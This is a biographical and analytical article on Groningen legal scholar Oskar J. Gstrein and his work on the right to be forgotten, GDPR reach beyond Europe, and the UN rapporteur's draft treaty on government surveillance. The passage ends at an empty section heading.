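# Oskar J. Gstrein: career and legal scholarship on digital rights

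## Education, posts and collaborators

Oskar Josef Gstrein is a legal scholar at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands. He holds the chair in Data Governance and Digital Autonomy at Campus Fryslân, the university's interdisciplinary faculty in Leeuwarden. Digital autonomy here means the ability of people and institutions to decide how their data and digital systems are used. He also directs the faculty's bachelor's programme in Data Science and Society. He writes about the law on what states and companies may do with information about people, and his work has moved from data protection through surveillance and digital identity to artificial intelligence.

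Gstrein was appointed to his chair in 2026. He was still an associate professor on 16 April, the date of the video interview in the University of Groningen's *Ars Boni 625 Digital Autonomy* (2026), and his staff page, the University of Groningen's *prof. dr. O.J. (Oskar Josef) Gstrein*, carried the new title by 1 September. The faculty celebrated the appointment at the opening of the academic year. Its announcement, the University of Groningen's *Two new adjunct professors strengthen Campus Fryslân’s interdisciplinary profile* (2026), gives his rank as "adjunct professor". In the United States an adjunct is usually a part-time teacher, but for Gstrein the title was a promotion. He was a first-generation student and told the university he had never imagined that studying could become a career.

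### Degrees and the Europa-Institut

Gstrein signs as Mag. Dr. Oskar Josef Gstrein, LL.M. His University of Groningen profile, *O.J. (Oskar Josef) Gstrein, Dr*, lists these titles but not the universities that awarded them. "Mag." stands for Magister, an older master's-level degree in German-speaking countries. The author's note to his article *Der geeinte Menschenrechtsschutz im Europa der Vielfalt* (2012) lists two, a Mag. iur. in law and a Mag. phil. in the humanities, along with the LL.M., a postgraduate master's in law. He received his doctorate between that article and 2016, when he published *Das Recht auf Vergessenwerden als Menschenrecht*, his book on the right to be forgotten, as "Dr." Gstrein. That right is a person's claim that others erase information about them, or remove it from search results for their name, once nothing justifies keeping it available.

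In 2012 he was a research associate at the Europa-Institut of Saarland University, in Germany, working for Thomas Giegerich, a professor of European and public international law. The Europa-Institut (2021) dates its foundation to 1951, the year of the treaty on the European Coal and Steel Community. The French occupation authorities had set up the university, which was bilingual, three years earlier. Many of the institute's lecturers are practitioners. The Europa-Institut's *Our lecturers* lists judges from both of Europe's top courts, members of the European Commission's legal service and a couple of ambassadors. It also lists Gstrein, who in 2023 was teaching a course there on privacy in the digital age, according to his University of Groningen profile of that October.

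Before he turned to data protection, Gstrein was interested in how Europe protects fundamental rights, as his 2012 article shows. Two European courts rule on these rights. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, is the final interpreter of EU law, and its rulings bind the courts of the member states. The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, belongs to a separate organisation, the Council of Europe, and hears complaints against states that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights. Every EU member state has joined the convention, but the EU itself has not. Someone harmed by an EU measure can therefore complain in Strasbourg only about a member state, even if that state merely carried out an EU decision.

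Gstrein set out the reasons for the EU to join the European Convention on Human Rights. The Strasbourg court could then review EU acts directly, and two lines of case law that had diverged would converge again. He also thought the EU's credibility was at stake, since it requires every country applying for membership to respect human rights. Much of the article concerns procedure, including a "co-respondent" mechanism under which the EU and a member state would defend a case together, so that the applicant need not work out which of them was responsible. If the EU's Court of Justice had not yet examined the EU act in question, it would get the chance to do so before the Strasbourg court ruled. None of this came into force, because the Court of Justice held in December 2014 that the draft accession agreement was incompatible with the EU treaties.

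Near the start of the article, Gstrein wrote that human rights need a working legal order before they bind anyone in practice, and this was as true in 2012 as in 1950.

### From the UN rapporteur's team to a chair

Gstrein came to Groningen as a senior researcher to work with Joseph Cannataci, the first UN Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy. Special Rapporteurs are unpaid independent experts whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints to report on one right or one country. They visit countries, question officials and publish findings, but they cannot compel anyone to act. Cannataci served the maximum of two three-year terms, from 2015 to 2021. According to the University of Groningen's *J.A. (Joseph / a.k.a. Joe) Cannataci, Prof*, he inspected the use of personal data and surveillance by police and intelligence services in countries including the United States, the United Kingdom, France,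 Germany, Argentina and South Korea.

Cannataci had held Groningen's chair in European Information Policy and Technology Law since 2011, and he co-founded its research group on security, technology and privacy. He is a lawyer and a chartered IT professional. He wrote his doctoral thesis on privacy and data protection in the 1980s and chaired a Council of Europe expert committee on data protection in the 1990s. Gstrein's part concerned internet governance, the rules and institutions that keep the internet running. The rapporteur's draft treaty on government surveillance dates from the same period.

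He also helped to organise workshops on privacy around the world. In *How to deal with the datafication of our society?*, he told Corporaal (2025) that he was struck at these workshops by a "hunger to use more data". He said nobody knew how to do so while respecting individual rights or taking account of easily stigmatised groups.

By March 2020 his academic address was the Data Research Centre at Campus Fryslân. The editors' biographies for Gstrein, Fröhlich and van den Berg's *Modernising European Legal Education (MELE)* (2023) describe him as an assistant professor in the faculty's Department of Governance and Innovation, in charge of the bachelor's programme. In March 2025 his University of Groningen profile listed him as associate professor of Human Dignity in the Digital Age and deputy head of the department.

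These institutions overlap. Campus Fryslân is a full faculty of the university but has no single discipline. Corporaal quotes Gstrein's description of its programmes as "mission-driven instead of discipline based". They start from a global problem, such as climate change or the spread of data collection, and look for answers in a particular place. Governance and Innovation is one of the faculty's departments, and Circular Economy is another. The Data Research Centre, which dates from 2017, brings together researchers from different fields who work on data. The Jantina Tammes School of Digital Society, Technology and AI, which is separate from Campus Fryslân, connects people across the university's faculties who work on digital subjects. Gstrein is its scholar for "data autonomy", his earlier term for digital autonomy.

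Gstrein has the most contact with students through the BSc in Data Science and Society, which he directs. It teaches data science together with the ethical, governmental and regulatory questions it raises, and he ties it to what he calls European and Dutch values. The programme aims to train "interdisciplinary bridge builders" and to build a network between universities and other organisations in the north of the Netherlands. This is his own account of the programme, but it fits his teaching record, which by 2023 included a Groningen law master's, a university-wide minor in data and a master's in computer vision at a nearby university of applied sciences.

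Outside the university, he belongs to the data protection experts network of Europol, the EU's police cooperation agency, and is a research fellow at the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio). He edits the *Yearbook on Data Autonomy* and sits on the editorial boards of *Technology and Regulation* and *ZEuS*, the German journal of European law that published his 2012 article.

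His about:intel biography also lists Cutting Crime Impact, a crime prevention project under the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme that covered predictive policing, the use of data to forecast where crime will happen. Gstrein is wary of security technology. In *Dr Oskar Josef Gstrein*, a profile by Efus, a European network on urban security, he asked whether societies would gradually give up individual autonomy for "an ideal of security that is impossible to achieve". He added that most current surveillance systems leave human rights and other social questions aside. His University of Groningen project list of September 2025 also includes DECIDE, a Dutch project on giving citizens a say over AI, and work on ransomware for the province of Fryslân.

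### Collaborators

Andrej Zwitter, a political theorist with a doctorate in law from Graz, did much to build the institution where Gstrein works. Universität Klagenfurt's page *Andrej Zwitter* lists him as co-founder and former dean of Campus Fryslân and founding director of the Data Research Centre. He now directs a centre for human and data sciences in Klagenfurt, Austria. Zwitter has written on humanitarian action, just war and the politics of emergencies. He is interested in governance, meaning who actually holds power over a technology, whatever the law provides. He and Gstrein edited *Identity and Privacy Governance* (2021), a collection whose topics range from a technical design for decentralised digital identity to the moral problems of managing identities. Since Zwitter's move to Austria, the two have co-written a 2026 article in the engineering journal *IEEE Access* with H. L. Mulvihill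 and Taís Blauth, another of Gstrein's co-authors from Groningen.

Dimitry Kochenov, a scholar of citizenship and EU law, was in Groningen's law faculty when he and Gstrein wrote *Digital Identity and Distributed Ledger Technology* (2020). He contributed a hostile view of citizenship, which states assign largely by accident of birth. He thinks most of what comes with it is a liability for the holder, because a weak passport shuts its owner out of the places where life is better. He and Gstrein therefore feared that digital identity systems would enforce this unjust system more efficiently, and they developed this concern in a chapter, *Blockchain and citizenship*. Their language is sometimes stronger than the argument needs, as when they write of the "totalitarian assumptions" behind citizenship, which also gives most people a vote and a secure right to stay somewhere.

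Gstrein wrote with Anne Beaulieu, a colleague at Groningen, on how to protect privacy in a society that turns more and more of life into data. His old institute, the Europa-Institut, has also remained a partner. It led the three-year project on legal education behind the 2023 book. The project joined eight European universities, according to Jean Monnet Saar's *New Book on Modernising European Legal Education (MELE)*. The book's editors included Giegerich, Gstrein's former professor, and Caspar van den Berg, then dean of Campus Fryslân.

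### Human dignity and the step from principle to rule

Gstrein puts his research under the heading "Human Dignity in the Digital Age". The theme is older than his Groningen title, as the subtitle of the 2016 book is already about whether human dignity has a future in the information age. Within that theme, he keeps returning to how general principles, such as human rights or ethical guidelines, become specific rules that somebody can apply. An earlier version of his University of Groningen staff page calls these "transformation processes".

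Gstrein most readily uses the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as an example. The EU adopted it in 2016 and has applied it since 2018. It is based on the principle that people should have some control over information about themselves, and it gives them rights and imposes duties on organisations that handle personal data. One duty is to fix the purpose for which data will be used. Gstrein explained to Corporaal that if a journalist records a conversation for a written interview, both sides agree on that purpose, and neither may later turn the recording into a podcast.

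He sees two weaknesses in this design. One is that the label on the data is static, while companies and governments want to reuse data freely, for instance to train language models. This slightly overstates how rigid the GDPR is, since it allows reuse for a purpose compatible with the first and gives extra leeway to research and statistics. But his point holds for anyone who wants to build an AI system from material that people supplied for an entirely different purpose.

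He also criticises data protection for focusing on individuals when automated systems can harm whole groups. He cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which automated decision systems discriminated against families. He argues that a threat to a group is hard for any one member to fight in court. However, a data protection authority can act on its own initiative, and in 2021 the Dutch authority fined the tax administration for discriminatory use of nationality data. By then the families had been living with the consequences for years, so the case probably supports Gstrein's argument more than it weakens it.

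Turning principles into rules also has effects outside Europe. Companies elsewhere often adopt EU rules because following one standard in every market is cheaper than following several. Governments also copy the rules, sometimes to make trade with the EU easier. Lawyers call this the Brussels effect. Where it occurs, European legislators decide what privacy means in practice for people who could not vote for them.

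## The right to be forgotten and the reach of European data law

The right to be forgotten became widely known through a dispute over two newspaper pages from 1998. In January and March of that year, the Barcelona daily *La Vanguardia* printed an official announcement of a property auction to recover social security debts. The announcement named Mario Costeja González, and a Google search for his name still led to both pages in March 2010, when he complained to Spain's data protection agency. He said that the debt proceedings had ended years before and that any mention of them was now irrelevant. He wanted the newspaper to remove or change the pages and Google to stop showing them.

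The agency cleared the newspaper, because the labour ministry had ordered the announcement's publication to attract as many bidders as possible, but it upheld the complaint against Google. Google went to court, and the Spanish judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret the EU's 1995 data protection directive. Google argued that its software treats personal data like anything else on the web, and that the company could not be the "controller" of data it did not know about and had no power over.

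In *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), the CJEU ruled against Google on both points. The judges reasoned that a search engine collects, stores and displays personal data, and that its operator decides why and how. They added that a search for a name gives any user a structured overview of the information online about that person. People may therefore require a search engine to remove links from the results for their name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant, excessive or out of date, even if the original publication was lawful. The main exception is for people whose role in public life gives others good reason to look them up.

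Lawyers call this delisting, and it deletes nothing at the source. *La Vanguardia* could keep its pages online, and readers could still reach them directly or by searching for other words. Gstrein and Beaulieu (2022), in *How to protect privacy in a datafied society?*, note that people call delisting a right to be forgotten "somewhat inaccurately". Gstrein (2020), in *Right to be Forgotten*, uses media theorist Marshall McLuhan's idea that the medium is the message to explain why delisting still matters. A debt notice at the top of the results for someone's name affects that person differently from the same notice in a library.

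### The doctoral book

Gstrein's 278-page doctoral book, *Das Recht auf Vergessenwerden als Menschenrecht*, came out with the German publisher Nomos in 2016. In it he went well beyond delisting to examine the idea that digital information should expire, much as memories fade. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, an Austrian legal scholar, had suggested this in 2007 and developed it in his book *Delete*. According to the publisher's summary, Gstrein asks whether data have become a burden that people must fight, and whether people need a mechanism that makes personal information decay so that they can keep their dignity.

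His answer, according to the same summary, is that forgetting in the broad sense is neither technically feasible nor appropriate, but can make good sense in particular contexts. The technical claim is hard to dispute, since nobody can retrieve every copy of a file that strangers have copied. Gstrein's 2020 article gives an example from the United States, where a website's producers had coerced women into pornographic videos. The women won millions in compensation but still could not get the videos off the internet. As for appropriateness, a general power to erase would also affect other people's photographs, letters and newspapers.

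The book connects the right to be forgotten to informational self-determination, the right of people to decide what information others may have about them. West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court derived this right from human dignity and the free development of personality in a 1983 ruling on a census. Gstrein has continued to base his argument on it.

EU legislators were meanwhile struggling with the same idea. The European Commission's 2012 draft of the GDPR contained something close to Mayer-Schönberger's version. By March 2014 critics had got it renamed the "right to erasure", but "right to be forgotten" returned to the heading after *Google Spain*. Article 17 now entitles people to erasure when, for instance, an organisation no longer needs their data or has processed them unlawfully, except where freedom of expression and information requires otherwise. Gstrein finds the article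 vague and regrets that nobody settled how delisting fits into it. He thinks the best basis for delisting is the right to object to processing, which obliges the controller to show an overriding reason to continue.

### How far a removal must reach

*Google Spain* also left open where a delisting applies. Google at first removed links only from its European sites, such as google.fr, so anyone in Paris could still find them on google.com. In May 2015 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, told Google to remove them from every version of its search engine. Google offered to block the results for users whose internet address placed them in the claimant's country, whichever version they used. The CNIL considered this insufficient and fined Google €100,000 in March 2016, as the CJEU's *C-507/17* (2019) records. It reasoned that the right offers little protection if users can get around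 it by changing the domain.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law does not require search engines to remove links worldwide. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-507/17* (2019), a search engine must delist links on its versions for all member states and discourage users in the EU from reaching them through other versions. EU law does not forbid worldwide removal, and IPPT's *Google v CNIL* (2019) quotes the passage that leaves national authorities free to order it where appropriate.

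Gstrein sharply criticized this last step. He understood the Court's caution about territory, but thought it had missed the chance to say when delisting is necessary and proportionate, and had returned the question to the member states. The EU had promoted the GDPR as one law for the whole Union, but he warned that a claimant might now get worldwide removal in France, removal by location in the Netherlands and purely national removal in Germany, and might look for the country with the most favourable rule. He titled a blog post on the case "The judgment that will be forgotten".

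The German Federal Constitutional Court addressed the gap within weeks, in two decisions of 6 November 2019. In the first, a man who had served his sentence for murder objected that searches for his name still brought up a news magazine's articles about the crime, published in 1982 and 1983 and kept in its online archive. The court ruled in his favour. The second case was brought by an employer's representative who did not want searches for her name to lead to a television programme that had portrayed her in a report on unfair treatment of staff. She lost, and the judges took the broadcaster's freedom of expression into account even though the dispute was formally between her and the search engine.

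Gstrein thinks these German decisions give delisting more substance than any ruling from the EU Court of Justice. They take account of how the public meaning of an event changes over time, and they consider the publisher's interests, if only indirectly. He suspects that a national legal order is better suited to this work because it has its own criminal and media law, while the EU has only harmonised data protection. Scholars have compared the resulting arrangement to a mobile, in which national and European courts balance each other and none ranks above the others. Gstrein accepts the comparison but notes that the German judges said little about the right's geographic scope, so their version of it probably stops at the German border.

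### Three labels, none accepted

In the full title of his 2020 article, Gstrein asks whether the right to be forgotten is data imperialism, a national privilege or a universal human right, but he does not choose one of the three.

Gstrein answers the charge of imperialism by arguing that the right to be forgotten is not purely European. He finds versions of it in court rulings, statutes or bills in Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Indonesia, Israel, Turkey and elsewhere, and estimates that more than a quarter of the world's states have seen considerable developments in this area. He also cites David Erdos and Krzysztof Garstka, who found that fifteen of the nineteen states in the G20 had general data protection laws, and that all but one of these laws let people challenge the continued publication of their data on wider grounds than inaccuracy.

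The estimate is generous. It consists mostly of the 47 states then in the Council of Europe, which Gstrein includes because of the Strasbourg court's case law. But in the 2018 case he relies on, *M.L. and W.W. v Germany*, the court ruled against the two people who wanted to be forgotten. The list also includes Russia, and Gstrein concedes that not every entry is desirable by the standards of human rights and democracy.

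Gstrein fears that the right to be forgotten will become a national privilege if courts apply *Google v CNIL* differently. He would like it to become a universal human right, and he offers human dignity as the means. Judges usually weigh privacy against expression. Gstrein proposes a spiral instead, in which law swings between the two but rises towards greater dignity. The idea is attractive, but I doubt it would help a judge decide an actual case, since a man who wants his conviction forgotten and a victim's family who want it remembered can both appeal to dignity.

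His procedural proposals are more useful. Gstrein would give decisions on removal requests to a public online dispute service, which smaller search engines could also use and where the original publisher could be heard. Google publishes totals and sample cases, but outsiders cannot review how it decides. By 24 October 2019 it had received about 866,000 requests covering 3.4 million links, and it had removed about 45 percent of those links.

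### The case against

Opponents first object that delisting often removes true and lawfully published information from search results. Most readers are unlikely to find a page that a search does not turn up. In *Google Spain* the Court said that the claimant's rights override, "as a rule", the public's interest in finding the information, which put freedom of expression at a disadvantage from the start. CIMA, an American centre that supports independent media abroad, asks how democracies can function if citizens cannot find information about public officials or corporate filings. The exception for public figures partly answers this concern, but it does not cover people who may matter to the public only later, such as a bankrupt who later runs for office or a doctor who moves to a new town.

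Archivists and historians also argue that nobody can tell in advance which details will matter, and that a record is no longer reliable evidence once its subjects have edited it piece by piece. Delisting removes a link but leaves the source unchanged, which is why Gstrein's defence of it relies so heavily on that distinction.

Another criticism is that the law asks a private company to weigh one person's privacy against another's speech, hundreds of thousands of times, without a hearing. The company also has an incentive to remove too much, because it can be fined for wrongly refusing a request but usually faces no penalty for wrongly granting one. Gstrein largely agrees with this criticism, and his biggest procedural concern is that the publisher has no part in the process. His remedy has a drawback, though, because telling a newspaper that someone wants an article delisted reveals who is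 asking. Erdos has argued that Google should cut back the notices it already sends to website owners.

The objection with the widest consequences is that one country would be exporting its law to others. If a French authority may decide what people in Brazil can find, it is hard to explain why a Russian or Chinese authority may not do the same to people in France. Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer at Stanford, pressed this point before the *CNIL* hearing. Gstrein replied in a footnote that the censorship argument raises a serious concern but "does not ultimately address the fundamental issue". That seems to me to dismiss the objection too quickly, because the danger comes from the precedent, which others could copy without being bound by Europe's safeguards, however good those are.

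### Power or values

A year later he had moved much closer to the critics on this last point. Gstrein and Zwitter (2021), in *Extraterritorial application of the GDPR*, argue that the EU should not rely on applying its data law abroad to spread its values. Article 3 of the GDPR covers companies anywhere in the world that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Gstrein and Zwitter could hardly think of a significant international data operation that falls outside it. A contributor to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, gives the example of someone in the EU who books a trip to California on an American travel agency's website. Because the site takes euros and has a French version, the agency may fall under European law.

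Gstrein and Zwitter call this a power-based approach because it relies on the size of the European market, as the Brussels effect does. They prefer a value-based approach, which would rest on the free consent of everyone bound by the rules, and give two practical reasons. Power can shift, so countries used to following European rules might one day follow Chinese ones. European authorities also cannot enforce what the GDPR promises, which leaves people with false expectations of their rights.

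Their second case study is the transfer of data to other countries. The European Commission can declare that a country protects data adequately, and companies may then send data there without further safeguards. Japan and South Korea both changed their laws to obtain such a decision, and in both cases the assessment was part of a larger package with a trade agreement. The CJEU struck down two successive arrangements with the United States after the Austrian activist Max Schrems complained about American surveillance. The second ruling, in July 2020, left more than 5,300 companies without the legal basis they had used. Gstrein and Zwitter point out that the Court examined American intelligence programmes in detail but cannot do the same for those of EU member states, because the treaties leave national security to them.

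Gstrein and Zwitter would put more effort into treaties, chiefly the Council of Europe's Convention 108+. One objection is that treaties are slow, and that a law which stopped at the border would let companies escape it by moving their offices. Gstrein and Zwitter acknowledge that the GDPR has done much for data protection worldwide and that the contrast between power and values is too simple. Their argument is more convincing as a warning against relying only on the GDPR's reach beyond Europe.

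In their article, Gstrein and Beaulieu compare European data protection with American, German and Latin American traditions and with newer proposals, such as adding statistical noise to datasets so that nobody can identify individuals. They conclude that no single solution will work worldwide. One of their examples is habeas data, a right in several Latin American constitutions to obtain the information that authorities hold. In Argentina it helps families trace relatives who disappeared under the military dictatorship of 1976 to 1983. People with that history have reason to want archives opened, so they may see a right to be forgotten differently.

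In 2021 Gstrein hoped to find common denominators, and in 2022 he worried about a "monoculture of privacy" based on the lowest common denominator. These positions are compatible if countries share a short list of principles and each writes its own rules. In that case, delisting is too specific a rule to be a good candidate for a universal right.

### Later rulings

The fragmentation that Gstrein predicted has not appeared where he most expected it. In March 2020 France's highest administrative court annulled the CNIL's fine. The CNIL had not weighed privacy against freedom of information before demanding worldwide removal, and the judges found no French statute that provided for such removal. In December 2022 the CJEU supplied some of the detail Gstrein had found lacking. It held in *TU and RE v Google* that a search engine must delist information if the claimant produces sufficient evidence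 that the information is manifestly inaccurate. The claimant does not need a court judgment first, and the search engine does not have to investigate.

The most important test is *Hurbain v Belgium*, which the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided in July 2023. In 1994 the newspaper *Le Soir* had reported on a fatal road accident and named the driver, a doctor, who was later convicted and then formally rehabilitated. The article went into a free online archive in 2008, and Belgian courts ordered the publisher, Patrick Hurbain, to replace the doctor's name with an X. The Grand Chamber held by twelve votes to five that the order did not violate Hurbain's freedom of expression. It listed seven criteria for such cases, including the time that has passed, the present interest of the information, the harm to the person and the effect on the press.

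The judgment supports Gstrein in one respect, because it guides courts in 46 states, most of which are either outside the EU or were free to treat the matter as one of EU law alone. It also fits the conclusion of his book better than the book's title. The judges said that a claim to be forgotten is not a self-standing right under the European Convention on Human Rights and can cover only certain situations. For archivists the result was worse than delisting, because the order changed the online article itself. Defenders of the right to be forgotten can no longer say that it leaves the source alone, although the judges gave weight to the survival of the unaltered original in the newspaper's own archive.

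Decisions outside Europe have been mixed, which has weakened Gstrein's reply to the charge of imperialism. Brazil's Supreme Court ruled in February 2021 that a general right to suppress truthful, lawfully obtained facts because time has passed is incompatible with the constitution. Argentina's Supreme Court rejected a television personality's delisting claim in June 2022. Gstrein had listed these two countries first among his examples. In August 2025, however, Canada's privacy commissioner found a limited right to delisting in existing law, though Google declined to follow his recommendation.

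In September 2025 the EU's General Court upheld the third data arrangement with the United States, which the Commission had approved in 2023 after Washington created a special court for complaints about surveillance. The challenger, the French politician Philippe Latombe, appealed. Gstrein and Zwitter had predicted that the United States would concede on remedies and that a new court case would follow, but the concession came from the kind of pressure they had advised against relying on.

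In December the CJEU decided *Russmedia*, a case about an advertisement on a Romanian website that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. The site took it down within an hour, but copies had already spread. The Court held that the operator of an online marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before they appear and check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's consent. The ruling deals with the copying problem that made Gstrein doubt a broad right to be forgotten in 2016. It also has private companies making decisions before publication, so the public dispute service he proposed for search engines would come too late to help.

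## State surveillance and digital identity

European data protection law mostly does not apply to intelligence services. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), began to reveal how much private communication such services were collecting. Germany and Brazil responded that November with a UN resolution on privacy in the digital age. In March 2015, again on their initiative, the Human Rights Council created the post of Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy (Talmon, 2018, *No need for legal instrument on electronic surveillance and privacy*).

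### A draft treaty from a research project

Joseph Cannataci, the first holder of the post, was already coordinating MAPPING, an EU-funded project on internet governance, privacy and intellectual property. The project brought together academics, lawmakers, internet providers, campaigners and companies, according to its *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's research database. The Draft Legal Instrument, a blueprint for a treaty on government-led surveillance and privacy, grew out of both roles. Between April 2016 and February 2018, the drafters held ten meetings in Europe and the United States and produced thirteen versions of the text. About 50 experts worked on it in Paris in September 2017, and the drafters then showed it to police officers at Interpol's headquarters in Lyon. The final version has 18 articles with a commentary.

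It is hard to tell how much Gstrein contributed to the text. He was working with Cannataci on internet governance, the part of MAPPING that produced the draft. In the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy* (2018), Cannataci credits the rapporteur, the project and a group of experts, but does not say who wrote which article. Gstrein (2020) was fairly critical of the draft in *Mapping power and jurisdiction on the internet*, although it came from a project in which he had done research, as his funding note discloses.

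### How the draft would have worked

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, already forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy but does not define "arbitrary". Shany (2018), in *Israel and international on-line surveillance standards*, describes the draft as an attempt to give that phrase a more specific meaning.

The draft defines surveillance as any monitoring of people, listening to their conversations or collecting data about them, by a state or by others on its orders or behalf. This includes metadata such as who called whom, when and from where. The definition covers both a detective who asks for one suspect's phone bill and an agency that taps an undersea cable. Gstrein concluded that this makes the usual distinction between targeted and mass surveillance less important, and that arguing over the word "mass" can turn into a "mock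 debate". He wanted equally strict criteria for both. Intelligence officials who commented on the draft asked instead for a more practical definition of targeted surveillance and of the limited use of bulk collection. Their objection has merit because an agency that collects in bulk often has no suspect yet, so a judge cannot assess its request as she would a request about one person.

The draft exempts only the surveillance of military personnel. For any other surveillance, a state would need a specific law with oversight, safeguards and remedies. The same requirement would apply to police forces, foreign intelligence services and private firms working for either. An outside body would also have to assess how any new surveillance system affects human rights before the state could use it. States could use surveillance only to fight crime or to protect public safety or state security. The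 European Convention on Human Rights also allows interference with privacy for a country's economic well-being, but the drafters left this out, reasoning that a government can make serious economic harm a crime and investigate it as one.

Gstrein found a gap in how the draft treats existing data. The draft sets different duties for data from surveillance systems and data collected for another purpose. He doubted that officials could always tell the two apart, for instance when they reinterpret old surveillance files or combine public posts with secret material.

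Under the draft, a measure that serves a permitted purpose must also pass a three-step proportionality test. It must be capable of achieving its purpose, it must be the least intrusive measure that can do so, and its benefit must justify its effect on people's rights.

Suppose someone has set fire to three warehouses on three different nights, and the police ask a phone company for the records of every phone that connected to nearby masts during the whole month. The request could achieve its purpose, because the records could show who was near all three fires. But it is not the least intrusive measure. The fire brigade knows roughly when each fire began, so the police could ask for one hour from each night and receive only the numbers that appear all three times. A judge would then have to decide whether even this is justified, since a few night-shift workers will probably be on the list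 and have to explain themselves. The judge is likely to allow it if people were asleep in the buildings, but may well refuse if the arsonist only burned some empty crates.

The steps put the questions in a useful order, but judges could still disagree in good faith on the last one. Gstrein thought that states that could not agree on what "necessary" and "proportionate" mean would at least have to appoint an institution to decide case by case.

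Article 16 of the draft would have created an international body to handle police requests for data held in another country. If a phone company keeps its records abroad, the police normally have to ask that country's authorities for help, which can take months. Under the draft, they could have applied to the new body, which would have included experts from every participating state. A Human Rights Defender would have represented the people whose data the police wanted, who would usually not know about the request. The body would also have monitored whether states complied with the treaty.

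Gstrein called this solution compelling but strongly doubted that states would give up so much control over criminal investigations, let alone over intelligence. He pointed out that not even the EU planned a central authority of this kind. The EU's rules on electronic evidence, which have applied since August 2026, support his point, since they let a prosecutor or judge in one member state send an order directly to a company in another.

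### The reception in Geneva

Cannataci presented the draft to the Human Rights Council in March 2018 without asking it to adopt the text. In his report, he conceded that support was not yet uniform enough and suggested that a viable text might be ready "possibly even by 2021". Police organisations had shown strong interest but wanted two or three more years of consultation. Bar associations supported the draft, while civil society groups feared that some states would use negotiations to weaken existing protections.

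Ermert reported in *UN Rapporteur For Privacy Rebuffed On Surveillance Oversight Negotiations* (2018) that the United States, China and the EU all rejected talks. The American delegate said that each country's surveillance framework was "complex and different". According to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Discusses the Right to Privacy, and Commercial Surrogacy* (2018), China saw no common international understanding on which to build. Brazil and Germany had brought the subject to the UN, but Brazil, speaking for both, considered a binding instrument unnecessary because international law already protected privacy. The German government later told its parliament that it saw no gap in the law and knew of no state prepared to join such a treaty. Talmon concluded that Germany had, for the moment, prioritised national security.

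Cannataci replied that the existing right to privacy consists of thirty-seven words, which state a right but do not amount to a legal framework. He sympathised with the fear that repressive governments would hijack negotiations, but said that avoiding them would not solve the problem. When his mandate ended in July 2021, no treaty was close to being agreed.

### Gstrein's case for blocs of trust

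In 2020 Gstrein compared the draft with another global proposal, the Digital Geneva Convention. Brad Smith of Microsoft had suggested it in 2017, naming it after the 1949 convention that protects civilians in war. States would promise not to attack technology companies or critical infrastructure. They would also promise to help companies deal with attacks, report software flaws to the makers instead of hoarding them, and show restraint in developing, spreading and using cyberweapons.

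Gstrein took the plan seriously even though a company had written it. Microsoft has customers everywhere and gains from stable rules that do not depend on where someone lives. The plan asks states to report software flaws to vendors, as the NSA did in early 2020 when it told Microsoft about a serious flaw in Windows that the agency could have exploited. But Gstrein doubted Microsoft's claim to neutrality, because the company had won a Pentagon cloud contract worth $10 billion, since cancelled, and had supported the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law that makes it easier for police to obtain data held abroad. He also found the plan thin, because it does not define surveillance, barely covers proportionality and leaves out cross-border requests and enforcement. Thirty-four companies signed a Cybersecurity Tech Accord in 2018, but governments did not take up the convention.

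The Draft Legal Instrument is far more detailed, but Gstrein still thought it could claim to be only "a modest step" towards consensus. States disagreed on what surveillance is, when it is proportionate and who should enforce the rules. He recalled that a coalition led by western countries had blocked an attempt in 2012 to give states more control of the internet through a UN agency. He also thought there might be good reasons for different standards, because people in different cultures use the internet differently. He considered universal regulation of surveillance mainly an academic exercise for the time being, adding "idealistic?; utopian?" in brackets.

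Gstrein also did not want each country to retreat behind its own borders. Russia already required companies to store its citizens' data in Russia, and Germans were discussing "digital sovereignty". As a middle way, he proposed blocs of trust, groups of states bound by a regional treaty that others may join or copy. His main example was Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty as modernised in 2018, which is less demanding than the GDPR but much more concrete than the UN's thirty-seven words. He also named the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty.

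In the UN Human Rights Council's *Right to privacy* (2019), Cannataci recalled his advice that every UN member should ratify Convention 108+, and noted that the convention's Article 11 covers national security, which the GDPR does not. He presented ratification as a step states could take immediately, and it was compatible with his hope for a universal treaty.

### Who stays outside

A bloc's weakness is that it binds only the states willing to join. In his 2018 report, Cannataci counted more than 70 countries with no privacy law and estimated that three-quarters of UN members had no detailed safeguards or remedies against surveillance by another state. He cited Yahoo as an example. American prosecutors had accused two Russian intelligence officers over the theft of data from 500 million accounts, and the press had reported that Yahoo scanned incoming mail for a US agency. A user in France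 had no obvious court to turn to in either case. A treaty among France and its neighbours would not have helped much, because the states most able to conduct surveillance abroad have little reason to accept its limits.

Gstrein acknowledged another danger, that the internet might become divided by region instead of by country. He relied on open membership to prevent this, but cited research by the Australian privacy scholar Graham Greenleaf suggesting that Latin American and African countries would struggle to meet the requirements of Convention 108+ and that most Asian countries would find it even harder.

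Joining a bloc does not guarantee strong safeguards either. A newer protocol to the Budapest Convention speeds up police access to data across borders. The American digital rights group EFF objected that it places few limits on what the police may collect. Citizen Lab (2025), a research group at the University of Toronto, argued that the protocol normalises inadequate human rights standards among its members. Gstrein had named the convention as a model, so the criticism affects his proposal directly.

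### What states have agreed to since

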